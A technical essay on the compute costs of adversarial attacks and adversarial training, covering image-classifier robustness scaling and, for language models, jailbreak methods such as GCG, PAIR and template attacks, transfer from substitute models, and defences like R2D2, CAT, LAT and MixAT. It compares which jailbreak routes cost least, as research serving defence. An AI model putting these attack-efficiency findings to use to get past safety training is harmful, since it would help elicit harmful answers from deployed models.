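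Under the power law, each additional point of accuracy takes a slightly smaller multiple of compute than the last, which can't be right for a quantity that can't exceed 100%. The law also overestimates the compute needed for higher accuracy. The 59.92% network took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, counting 27 forward passes per image as before. Under the power law, reaching 73.71% would take a billion times as much compute, or a million times as much with an exponent of 0.015, but Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with about 34 times as much.

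Most of the difference probably comes from the data. The 2023 networks trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 real images and at most a million synthetic ones, so much of the extra compute went into repetition, larger networks and longer attacks. Even in the 2023 study, robustness scaled better with synthetic data. In the later experiments, nearly every image was new to the network, and the image generators were better.

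Bartoldson and colleagues also found that earlier record-holders had used their compute inefficiently. The previous record network was trained on too little data for its size. With the same training compute, a network less than a third as large, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, about a point higher. A curve fitted to older training recipes can't be used to predict gains like this, which come from a better recipe.

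### Images that no longer match their labels

To find out which errors remain at the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network gets about 630 of these, roughly a quarter, wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the original images.

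People's accuracy was about 25% lower on average on the attacked images than on the originals. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, labelled it correctly. By this rule, 727 images had lost their original label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had, for example, given a horse the features of a dog. The others showed nothing recognisable.

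Assuming people would also correctly classify the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat it as support for their law. The support is weak because the three people were colleagues who knew the project, and because the attack targeted one network, so another network would have produced a different set of spoiled images.

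No amount of compute should be expected to bring the score to 100%, because a classifier should not have to call a picture a horse when everyone sees a dog. But these invalid images don't explain why the network is worse than people. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, a gap of 17 points, which is about the same as before. Closing that gap would still take more compute, better data or better methods.

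Invalid images may also harm training. When Bartoldson and colleagues ran their 10-step training attack on a test image of a horse, the result looked like a cross between a horse and a dog. If the attack does the same to training images, the network has to learn labels that no longer fit. Filtering out such images might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

### The current records

The CIFAR-10 record has not changed since 2024, and RobustBench still ranks the 73.71% network first. MeanSparse, a modified version that suppresses small variations inside the trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10%, below the original, under an attack adapted to the modification. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, nevertheless lists 75.28% as the best result.

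On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, Bunzel lists the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard as 62.12%, also from a MeanSparse network. This figure may also be too high, since RobustBench reports that an adapted attack cut MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%.

Some papers report higher ImageNet results than the leaderboard lists. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images and reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. They limited the compute by using only two or three attack steps and shrinking most images to 84 pixels wide, which leaves a seventh of the usual pixels. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% with synthetic images and larger models.

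An 11-point jump is far more than either CIFAR-10 law predicts from a bigger budget. One likely reason is that developers can collect billions of real photographs for ImageNet but have to generate images for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 laws may therefore be too pessimistic about tasks where real data is plentiful, though the gain from 2024 to 2025 was only half a point.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that every tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by 13.4 points, averaged over random noise, masks and image corruptions. The average includes no gradient attacks, so it is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the weights. For text classifiers, a separate case, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that scale helps the defender on some tasks.

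### The mismatch with human perception

A paper from March 2026 argues that the remaining vulnerability has a geometric cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary:

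d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and if they vary in only one, d is 1.

The dimension d was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently labels exponentially many images "cat" that no person would. A set that fills nearly all of image space passes close to every image, including every photograph of a dog, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from a low value to the full 3,072.

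If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this across 18 networks. The most robust ones had about 250 dimensions, still 25 times as many as the photographs have. For a few classes with the lowest dimensions, the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. The pattern was similar on ImageNet.

This evidence is correlational, and the way dimension is measured may partly produce the result. The samples start as random noise, which varies in nearly every direction. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples stay almost as varied as the noise, while a robust network requires larger changes. A low dimension could therefore be a result of robustness rather than its cause. The figure of 10 also covers only photographs in a dataset, whereas people can recognise cats in drawings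 and grainy pictures too.

If Salvatore and colleagues are right, though, adding compute to present methods is an inefficient way to gain robustness, because adversarial training shrinks these sets only as a side effect. They do not estimate how much compute a more direct method would need.

Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like judgment either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that made pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

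The average had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. But the most robust classifier, with 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, matched the person's answer in these disagreements no more often than the least robust, with 42.2%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Those networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

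## What it costs to attack and adversarially train a language model

A gradient attack takes far more compute on a language model than on an image classifier, because words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. The attacker has to swap one word for another and run the model to test each swap. The developer can avoid these tests during training by perturbing the numbers inside the model instead of the text. As a result, some adversarial training runs take only as much compute as a few gradient attacks, compared with tens of millions for a large run on images. However, attackers can also use methods that need no gradients and take much less compute.

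### Why each step takes so many passes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how to change those numbers to make a chosen answer more likely, but a slightly changed embedding usually matches no token. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to pick promising replacement tokens, and has to check them with forward passes.

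The standard gradient attack on text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023. Attackers use it for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Each step computes one gradient, tests a batch of candidate token replacements and keeps the best. With 128 candidates, a step takes about as much compute as 130 forward passes, or 65 times the compute of a PGD step. It also changes only one token, while a PGD step can adjust every pixel.

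Many researchers use larger settings. For example, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) runs GCG for up to 250 steps with 512 candidates per step.

| Attack | Steps | Passes per step | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on an image | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| GCG with 128 candidates | 10 | 130 | 1,300 |
| GCG with 512 candidates | 250 | 514 | 128,500 |

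Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of their attack on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes 330 trillion FLOPs. This is lower than the roughly 820 trillion needed at 100 tokens per pass because their count allows for caching, which saves the model from reprocessing the unchanged start of the prompt. All 250 steps take about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is about 27,000 times the compute of a PGD-20 attack on a WideResNet-70-16 and half the compute of an ordinary 100-epoch CIFAR-10 training run on the mid-sized WideResNet-28-10.

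A single attack is still inexpensive. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 1.3 seconds per step with 512 candidates on an H100 GPU. At that speed, a 500-step attack takes 11 minutes and costs about $1.80 at $10 per GPU-hour. An attacker who wants one particular answer can easily afford that, but a developer who needs thousands of attacks for training would spend thousands of dollars.

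### Cheaper attacks without gradients

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks with risk-compute curves, which plot the share of harmful requests the target model has answered against the average FLOPs the attack has used. They tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds and at most ten steps per request. Besides GCG, they ran PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and JailBroken, which inserts the request into ready-made templates. Another model judged each answer.

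The paper's absolute figures don't match its formula. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, the formula gives about 210 trillion FLOPs for the gradient and candidates in one GCG step, or about 246 trillion if the answer and the judge are included. But the paper lists only 59.3 trillion FLOPs for reaching 50% success on one 8B model, which is less than a single step requires. Its template figure for the same model is also about a quarter of what the formula gives for one attempt. A common factor of four would explain both discrepancies, so the ratios between the figures are probably sound.

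This table shows the compute needed for 50% success as a multiple of what the templates needed on the same model:

| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1 | 2.5 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 1 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 1 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 1.5 | not reached in 10 steps |
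| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 1 | 1.8 | 7.7 |

Templates needed the least compute to reach 50% success on every model that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked directly. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of compute, but little protection against those that don't.

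Part of that contrast comes from the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer. This adds about 32 trillion FLOPs to every attempt, whatever the size of the target. An attacker who reads the answers doesn't need a judge, and by the formula, a template attempt on the 7B model then takes only about 3.5 trillion FLOPs. Without the judge, I estimate that compute would increase roughly 35-fold for templates and 60-fold for GCG between the 0.5B and 7B models. Templates on the 7B model would need about 150 times less compute than GCG, instead of 18 times less.

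Safety training can even reduce the compute the gradient attack needs. GCG succeeded within ten steps on 36% of requests to Qwen3 4B before extra safety training and on 67% after it. That training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look very different from the token strings that GCG finds.

An attacker can also save compute by sampling more answers to the same prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a prompt it refused before. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one GCG step takes about 90 times as much compute as sampling one more 256-token answer. By sampling many answers per prompt, they matched the success of standard attacks with up to 100 times less compute.

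### Attacking through a smaller model

As with images, an attacker without the target's weights can run GCG on a substitute model and try the resulting text on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with Qwen3 8B as the target. The substitute, listed in their results as Qwen2.5 0.5B, needs about a sixteenth as much compute per step. After ten steps, the text worked on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off below 50%.

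It is uncertain how small the substitute was, because the paper's description of its experiments names an 8B model instead. Ten steps is also a short run for GCG. Still, more steps on the substitute eventually stopped helping, which suggests that the main problem with a substitute is how well the text transfers.

### Running the token search inside training

A developer who follows the approach used for image classifiers has to run GCG throughout training. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, introduced one such method, R2D2. Training the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr with R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. The improvement was smaller against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR.

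*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2. These counts match five GCG steps with 512 candidates each. Running a new attack for every example would multiply training compute by about 860, compared with 7.7 for PGD-10.

R2D2 avoids most of this by keeping a pool of earlier adversarial texts and refreshing only some of them at each iteration. The published total is 165.6 million passes for 2,000 iterations of 256 examples, or about 323 passes per example, which implies that only about an eighth of the examples get a fresh attack. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per batch on one A100, which would make 871 GPU-hours for the whole run. *HarmBench* reports 128, and the partial refreshing would explain the difference.

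### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with PGD on the embeddings. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, but the developer can feed them directly into the model. Their methods, CAT and CAPO, take 10 PGD steps per example. This requires 10 forward and 10 backward passes, about 128 times fewer passes than R2D2 needs for a fresh attack. Each embedding can move by only a small fraction of the average embedding's size. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, while CAPO uses a loss that keeps the trained model close to the original.

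The whole CAPO run took 553,000 passes, 299 times fewer than R2D2. Part of the reduction came from attacks that needed less compute, with CAPO using about 24 passes per example, 13 times fewer than R2D2's average of 323. The rest came from training on 22 times fewer examples. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single attack step and got similar robustness, with a slightly worse trade-off against usefulness.

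Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the model by perturbing the activations that one layer passes to the next. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed it for language models as a defence against failures that developers haven't found before release, since it needs no examples of inputs that trigger them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) optimized the perturbations to elicit specific harmful answers and combined them with attacks on the embeddings.

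Their training took 9 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The difference in GPU-hours was much smaller, about 36-fold, probably because a GPU can test hundreds of GCG candidates at once but has to run PGD steps in sequence. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone brought it down to 3.9%, so most of the improvement didn't need adversarial training.

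### Whether the cheap training stops token attacks

Training against perturbed embeddings doesn't obviously protect a model from attacks that use real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, though the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how the protection transfers to text. Training on short token attacks may also protect against longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which training against added text of one length protected against attacks whose length grows with the square of that length.

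The most useful comparison of costs and results comes from *MixAT* (2025). Its own method starts from reworded harmful requests, which take little compute to generate, and runs PGD on their embeddings. A variant uses GCG for 10% of the examples. These are the results for Zephyr 7B:

| Training | GPU-hours | Cost | GCG success | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
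| No defence | – | – | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | $192 | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 13.3 (A100) | $20 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, more robust version | 1.7 (H200) | $8 | 20% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | 2.1 (H200) | $11 | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 16 (H200) | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 uses the most compute and is the only method that stopped GCG completely, but over three-quarters of the harmful requests still succeeded with at least one of the seven kinds of attack. Adding a few GCG examples to MixAT increased its training compute nearly eightfold and reduced GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%, a difference of four requests out of the 40 tested. All of these defences also made the model refuse many more harmless requests written to sound dangerous.

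The figures for LAT may understate how well it works. No GCG attacks succeeded against a LAT version of Llama 3 8B that LAT's developers released, but 17.5% succeeded when *MixAT* retrained the model with the public code. Either the method is sensitive to its settings or the public code leaves something out.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared the methods on language models that they had turned into text classifiers. With Llama 3.1 8B and film reviews, the results favoured the cheap methods:

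| Training | Trillion FLOPs per training step | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% |
| LAT | 167 | 2% |

R2D2 had only five rounds of attacks here, and He and colleagues say that it might improve with more.

The ranking reversed on a password task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens. GCG succeeded against a 1.4-billion-parameter model 92% of the time without a defence, 88% after LAT and 4% after R2D2. The attack adds 10 tokens, which is a large change to such a short input, and training on small perturbations of the activations apparently doesn't prepare a model for it. GCG ran for only ten steps in all these tests, so a longer attack might do better against any of the defences.

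He and colleagues also tried to reduce the compute LAT needs by calculating the perturbations on a smaller copy of the model. Removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers reduced the compute for a training step by about 20%, but GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%. With half the neurons in those layers removed, it rose to 89%. LAT may also have a more basic limit. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that perturbing activations explores only nearby activations, while real jailbreaks probably have more complicated effects.

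### The defender's bill in attacks

On images, the developer and the attacker use the same kind of attack. On text, the developer can train with an attack of 20 passes while an attacker using GCG may need more than 100,000. The break-even number therefore depends heavily on the attacker's method. Dividing the published totals for CAPO and R2D2 by the passes for each attack gives:

| Attack | Equivalent attacks, CAPO training | Equivalent attacks, R2D2 training |
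|---|---|---|
| GCG, 250 steps with 512 candidates | 4 | 1,300 |
| PGD-10 on embeddings | 28,000 | 8.3 million |
| One template attempt | 220,000 | 66 million |

The template row assumes 100 tokens per training pass and 250 per answer. Caching would raise the figures for GCG somewhat. Running times give a similar result. In the *MixAT* comparison, LAT took 100 minutes on one H200, about as long as nine 500-step GCG attacks on an H100.

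These numbers cover only adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from a finished language model, whereas the earlier figures for images covered training from scratch. But a developer would train the language model anyway, so the defence adds only the compute used for fine-tuning.

The middle row matters when the attacker can run the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights and only wants a harmful answer can perturb the embeddings directly, as the developer does, instead of searching for text that works. GCG is necessary only when the input has to be text, for example because the target runs on a company's servers.

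## Who gains when attacker and defender both spend more compute

The largest study of this question on language models found that the attacker gains when attacker and defender both double their compute. The attacker's advantage seems to shrink as models grow, and a reanalysis of the same data supports this. But the trend would have to continue far beyond the model sizes tested before a single attack took as much compute as adversarial training.

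### A slope on logarithmic axes

A break-even number compares the two sides' compute at one point. To see what happens as both amounts grow, choose a success rate, such as 2%, and measure the attack compute A needed to reach it on a single input. Then repeat the measurement on models that have had different amounts of adversarial training, D. If the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, then

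A ∝ Dˢ

where s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling D doubles A, so the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, doubling D raises A by only 41%. An attacker who also doubles has compute left over and will succeed more often. A slope above 1 would favour the defender.

The slope is separate from the size of the gap, so a defender who uses a thousand times as much compute as the attacker can still have a slope of 1.

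### Training classifiers against GCG

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, applied this measure to two families of open-weight models, Pythia (ten models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Pythia is useful here because its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to the number of parameters.

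Howe and colleagues trained the models as classifiers to detect spam, identify positive film reviews, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords matched, and identify the longer of two words. An attack on a classifier works if it changes the answer, so nobody has to judge whether it succeeded. Even the smallest models did well on most of the tasks. The exceptions were the two conversation tasks, where accuracy was between 59% and 71% and guessing would give 50%, so the results on those tasks are for weak classifiers.

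The main attack was GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of the text and tested 128 candidates per iteration. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training examples using the current model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, including up to 800 from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and ones the model got badly wrong. They increased the training attack from 8 iterations in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working. To keep total compute similar across model sizes, they gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5.

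On this schedule, the attacks in a five-round run take about as much compute as 325 attacks at the test strength of 128 iterations, and those in a 60-round run take about as much as 3,400. These break-even numbers are in the same range as R2D2's 1,300 and far below the millions for image classifiers, mainly because the developer attacks so few examples.

### Attack success grows smoothly with compute

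Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Ten iterations of GCG succeeded on nearly all film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But the attack succeeded more often on spam against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and model size made no difference on the word-length task.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect. If p is the probability of success and C the attack compute, the results roughly follow

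log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ. While success is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and p ≈ 10ᵇCᵃ, so the success rate grows as a power of compute. Once success is nearly certain, the failure rate falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ.

For GCG, the exponent a, which relates attack compute to the odds of success, was between about 1 and 2.5 on most tasks, judging by the plots in a February 2025 version of Howe and colleagues' paper. With a = 1.5, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 32, which raises a success rate of 2% to 39%. Gradient attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers, by contrast, achieve most of their success in the first few dozen passes. This is likely because PGD soon finds nearly the worst allowed perturbation, whereas a few dozen token swaps explore only a tiny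 part of the possible texts.

The study also included an attack that tries random ten-token strings until one works. For this attack, a was only about 0.15 to 0.4 on spam and film reviews. If every attempt had the same small chance of working, a would be 1 at low success rates. The lower values suggest that random strings soon work on some texts, while almost none work on the rest. GCG's values above 1 are consistent with each iteration improving on the last.

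Extra attack compute was less effective against larger models on some tasks. For every tenfold increase in model size, *a*, which measures this effectiveness, fell by 0.42 on film reviews and 0.33 on the helpfulness task. On spam, passwords and word length, *a* changed by between −0.08 and +0.07, and model size explained less than a tenth of its variation.

### Adversarial training helps, but attacks scale faster

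Five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers lose several points. The models also stayed robust when the test attack ran for 128 iterations, twice the maximum used in training.

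After adversarial training, more attack compute still raised the success rate smoothly, but from a lower starting point. In spam classification, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against the undefended classifiers and less than 10% of the time after a little adversarial training. Howe and colleagues report that this training used 0.001% of pretraining compute, but their plots of the spam runs begin at around 0.01%, so the actual amount was probably larger.

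They then plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the training compute. On spam, the line for every model size had a slope below 1. They concluded that this held for all the models they studied, so an attacker who doubles compute each time the defender does will succeed more and more often.

The paper compares the lines with a slope of 1 but doesn't give their slopes as numbers, so the advantage is hard to quantify. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, if both sides spent 100 times as much compute, the attacker would need only 10 times as much to keep a 2% success rate. With a = 1.5, the remaining factor of 10 would raise the success rate to 39%.

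The slope is d/a, where ten times the training compute divides the attacker's odds of success by 10ᵈ and ten times the attack compute multiplies them by 10ᵃ. Training does lower the attacker's odds here, but GCG improves so quickly with compute that the odds still rise when both sides increase their compute by the same factor.

Some of the measurements are rough. The researchers tested each model on 500 examples, so a 2% success rate corresponds to about ten successful attacks, and they estimated the compute needed to reach that rate by interpolating between iterations. They also found a bug that had undercounted the attack FLOPs for the 11.6-billion-parameter model and corrected the affected plot by hand. The bug shouldn't affect the slopes in the spam comparison of attack and defence, because the largest of the nine models compared there has 6.7 billion parameters.

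The conclusion also changed during the project. Gleave (2024) presented the team's earlier results in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* He said that an attacker's compute had to grow in proportion to the defender's, which is a slope of 1, and that the balance between attack and defence didn't change much with model size. The later paper's results are less favourable to the defender on how fast the attacker's compute must grow, but more favourable on the effect of model size.

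### Larger models shift the balance

On the same plots, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left. This means that for a given share of pretraining compute spent on defence, the attacker has to spend a larger share to attack a larger model than a smaller one. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

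This shift isn't caused by measuring compute as a share of pretraining. For Pythia, converting shares to FLOPs multiplies attack compute and training compute by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more FLOPs, because the compute per round grows in proportion to model size. The training schedule may account for part of the difference in rounds. After five rounds, the largest models had trained against 64-iteration attacks, while the smallest, which were scheduled for 60 rounds in total, had only reached attacks of about 13 iterations. A fairer comparison would use the same schedule for every size.

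The paper is not entirely consistent about how much model size helps. It concludes that adversarial training becomes increasingly effective on larger models, but it also reports that large and small models benefit proportionally, so a large model keeps its initial advantage without adding to it.

### Holding the attack fixed

Jeremy Canale reanalysed the released data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), registering his method before looking at the outcomes. He measured how much adversarial training a model needs to meet a fixed target. The target required a 128-iteration GCG attack to succeed at most 10% of the time, both when the model first reached the target and at the next test, and clean accuracy to stay within 2 points of its starting value. The training compute includes the compute used to search for adversarial examples.

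The main analysis covers spam, with eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and two runs of each. All 16 runs met the target. The compute the defence needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, so the defence's compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Between those two models, the FLOPs used rose about 33-fold for the defence and about 340-fold for pretraining.

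The exponent was also below 1 on the three other tasks that Canale analysed:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

After allowing for the number of analyses, he counts the first three results as evidence that defence needs less compute relative to attack as size increases, and the word-length result as undetermined. On spam, changing the target to 5% or 20%, or using a weaker test attack, gave exponents between 0.47 and 0.58.

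Preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the best result, but it can't correct a flaw in the training schedule. Canale points out that small models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably made their training use more compute than necessary and lowered the exponent. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same schedule, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, so this comparison is inconclusive. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the compute required rises faster among the larger models, in which case a curve fitted to small models would underestimate it for large ones.

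### How both results can be true

A slope below 1 seems to favour the attacker and an exponent below 1 seems to favour the defender, but the two numbers measure different things. Howe and colleagues keep the model the same and let the attacker run more iterations as the defender trains more. Canale keeps the attack at 128 iterations and makes the model larger. The attack's FLOPs still rise, but only because each iteration takes more compute on a larger model.

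The two results can be combined. Let k be the number of GCG iterations that a model can withstand before the success rate passes the target. If both patterns hold everywhere, the training compute needed is

D ∝ N^0.6 × k^(1/s)

Suppose a developer uses the same share of pretraining compute for defence at every model size, so D grows in proportion to N. Then k grows as N^(0.4s). With a slope of 0.5, a model a thousand times larger withstands about 4 times as many iterations, and each iteration takes a thousand times the compute. The attack therefore takes about 4,000 times as much compute, and the training takes 1,000 times as much. The defender gains from a larger model at a fixed share of compute, even though the attacker gains on any one model when both sides use more compute.

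This gain is slow. Training the model with 2.6 billion parameters takes about as much compute as 325 attacks of 128 iterations. Even with a slope of 1, which is better for the defender than the slopes in the study, the formula implies that one attack would take as much compute as training only if the model were about two million times larger. With the low end of Canale's interval, 0.42, the model would need to be about 20,000 times larger, with roughly 50 trillion parameters. These figures extrapolate too far beyond the data to be forecasts, but they suggest that the "long run" in which defence wins could be very far off.

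A defender only has to make an attack take more compute than a success is worth to the attacker, so the rising number of iterations an attack needs matters more than the ratio of its compute to the training compute.

### Moving the adversarial string

An attacker can often save compute by using an attack that the developer didn't train against. Howe and colleagues tested this by training models on attacks that put a string at the end of the text, then moving the string to 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving.

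With the attack string at the start of the text, no model was reliably robust. On the spam task, the attack success rate stayed at roughly 50% or more throughout training. Caching saves almost nothing when the start of the text changes, so this attack takes much more compute, and the test had only one run per model. The attacker therefore uses more compute per iteration but avoids most of the defence.

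Changing the attack algorithm had less effect when the new one was weaker. Models of all sizes that were trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, which needs no gradients. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

Training against a weak attack protected much less against a strong one. Training small models on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained this way met the 10% target. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so he couldn't estimate an exponent.

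The slope depends on which attacks both sides use. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was even worse for the defender when the test attack differed from the training attack. They also note that latent adversarial training, which takes much less compute, might improve the slope. A method that reduced compute by the same factor at every scale would move the line to the left without changing its slope. The slope would improve only if that factor grew as the developer trained more.

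Nobody has yet measured these slopes for chatbots in the same way. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests and found that larger ones resisted better, but they didn't adversarially train the models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed for jailbreak templates rises less with model size than the compute needed for GCG, so the shift towards the defender could also be much smaller against templates.

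## Complexity theory and defences that spend compute at inference time

Compute has so far been measured only for particular networks, attacks and training methods, so better methods might narrow the gap between what attackers and defenders need. Complexity theory suggests that some of the gap is permanent, because training a robust network is harder in the worst case than attacking one. A defender can make attacking the harder problem by doing the extra work when an input arrives instead of during training. But the defender must then repeat that work for every input, and on most systems nearly all inputs come from honest users.

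### The attacker's problem and the trainer's problem

Marro and Lombardi proved two results about ReLU classifiers, which are networks built from sums, multiplications by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results concern these two problems, where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all":

Attacker: ∃ x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Trainer: ∃ θ such that ∀ x′ within ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)

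The attacker wants to know whether a bad perturbation exists. Anyone who has one can confirm that it works by running the network once. Yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to confirm like this form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard.

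The trainer wants to know whether weights exist for which every perturbation fails. Even someone who has such weights can't quickly confirm that they work, because that requires ruling out every perturbation. Problems of this form, with a "there exists" followed by a "for all", make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust weights is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. According to a widely held conjecture, such problems would stay hard even with a machine that answered any NP question instantly.

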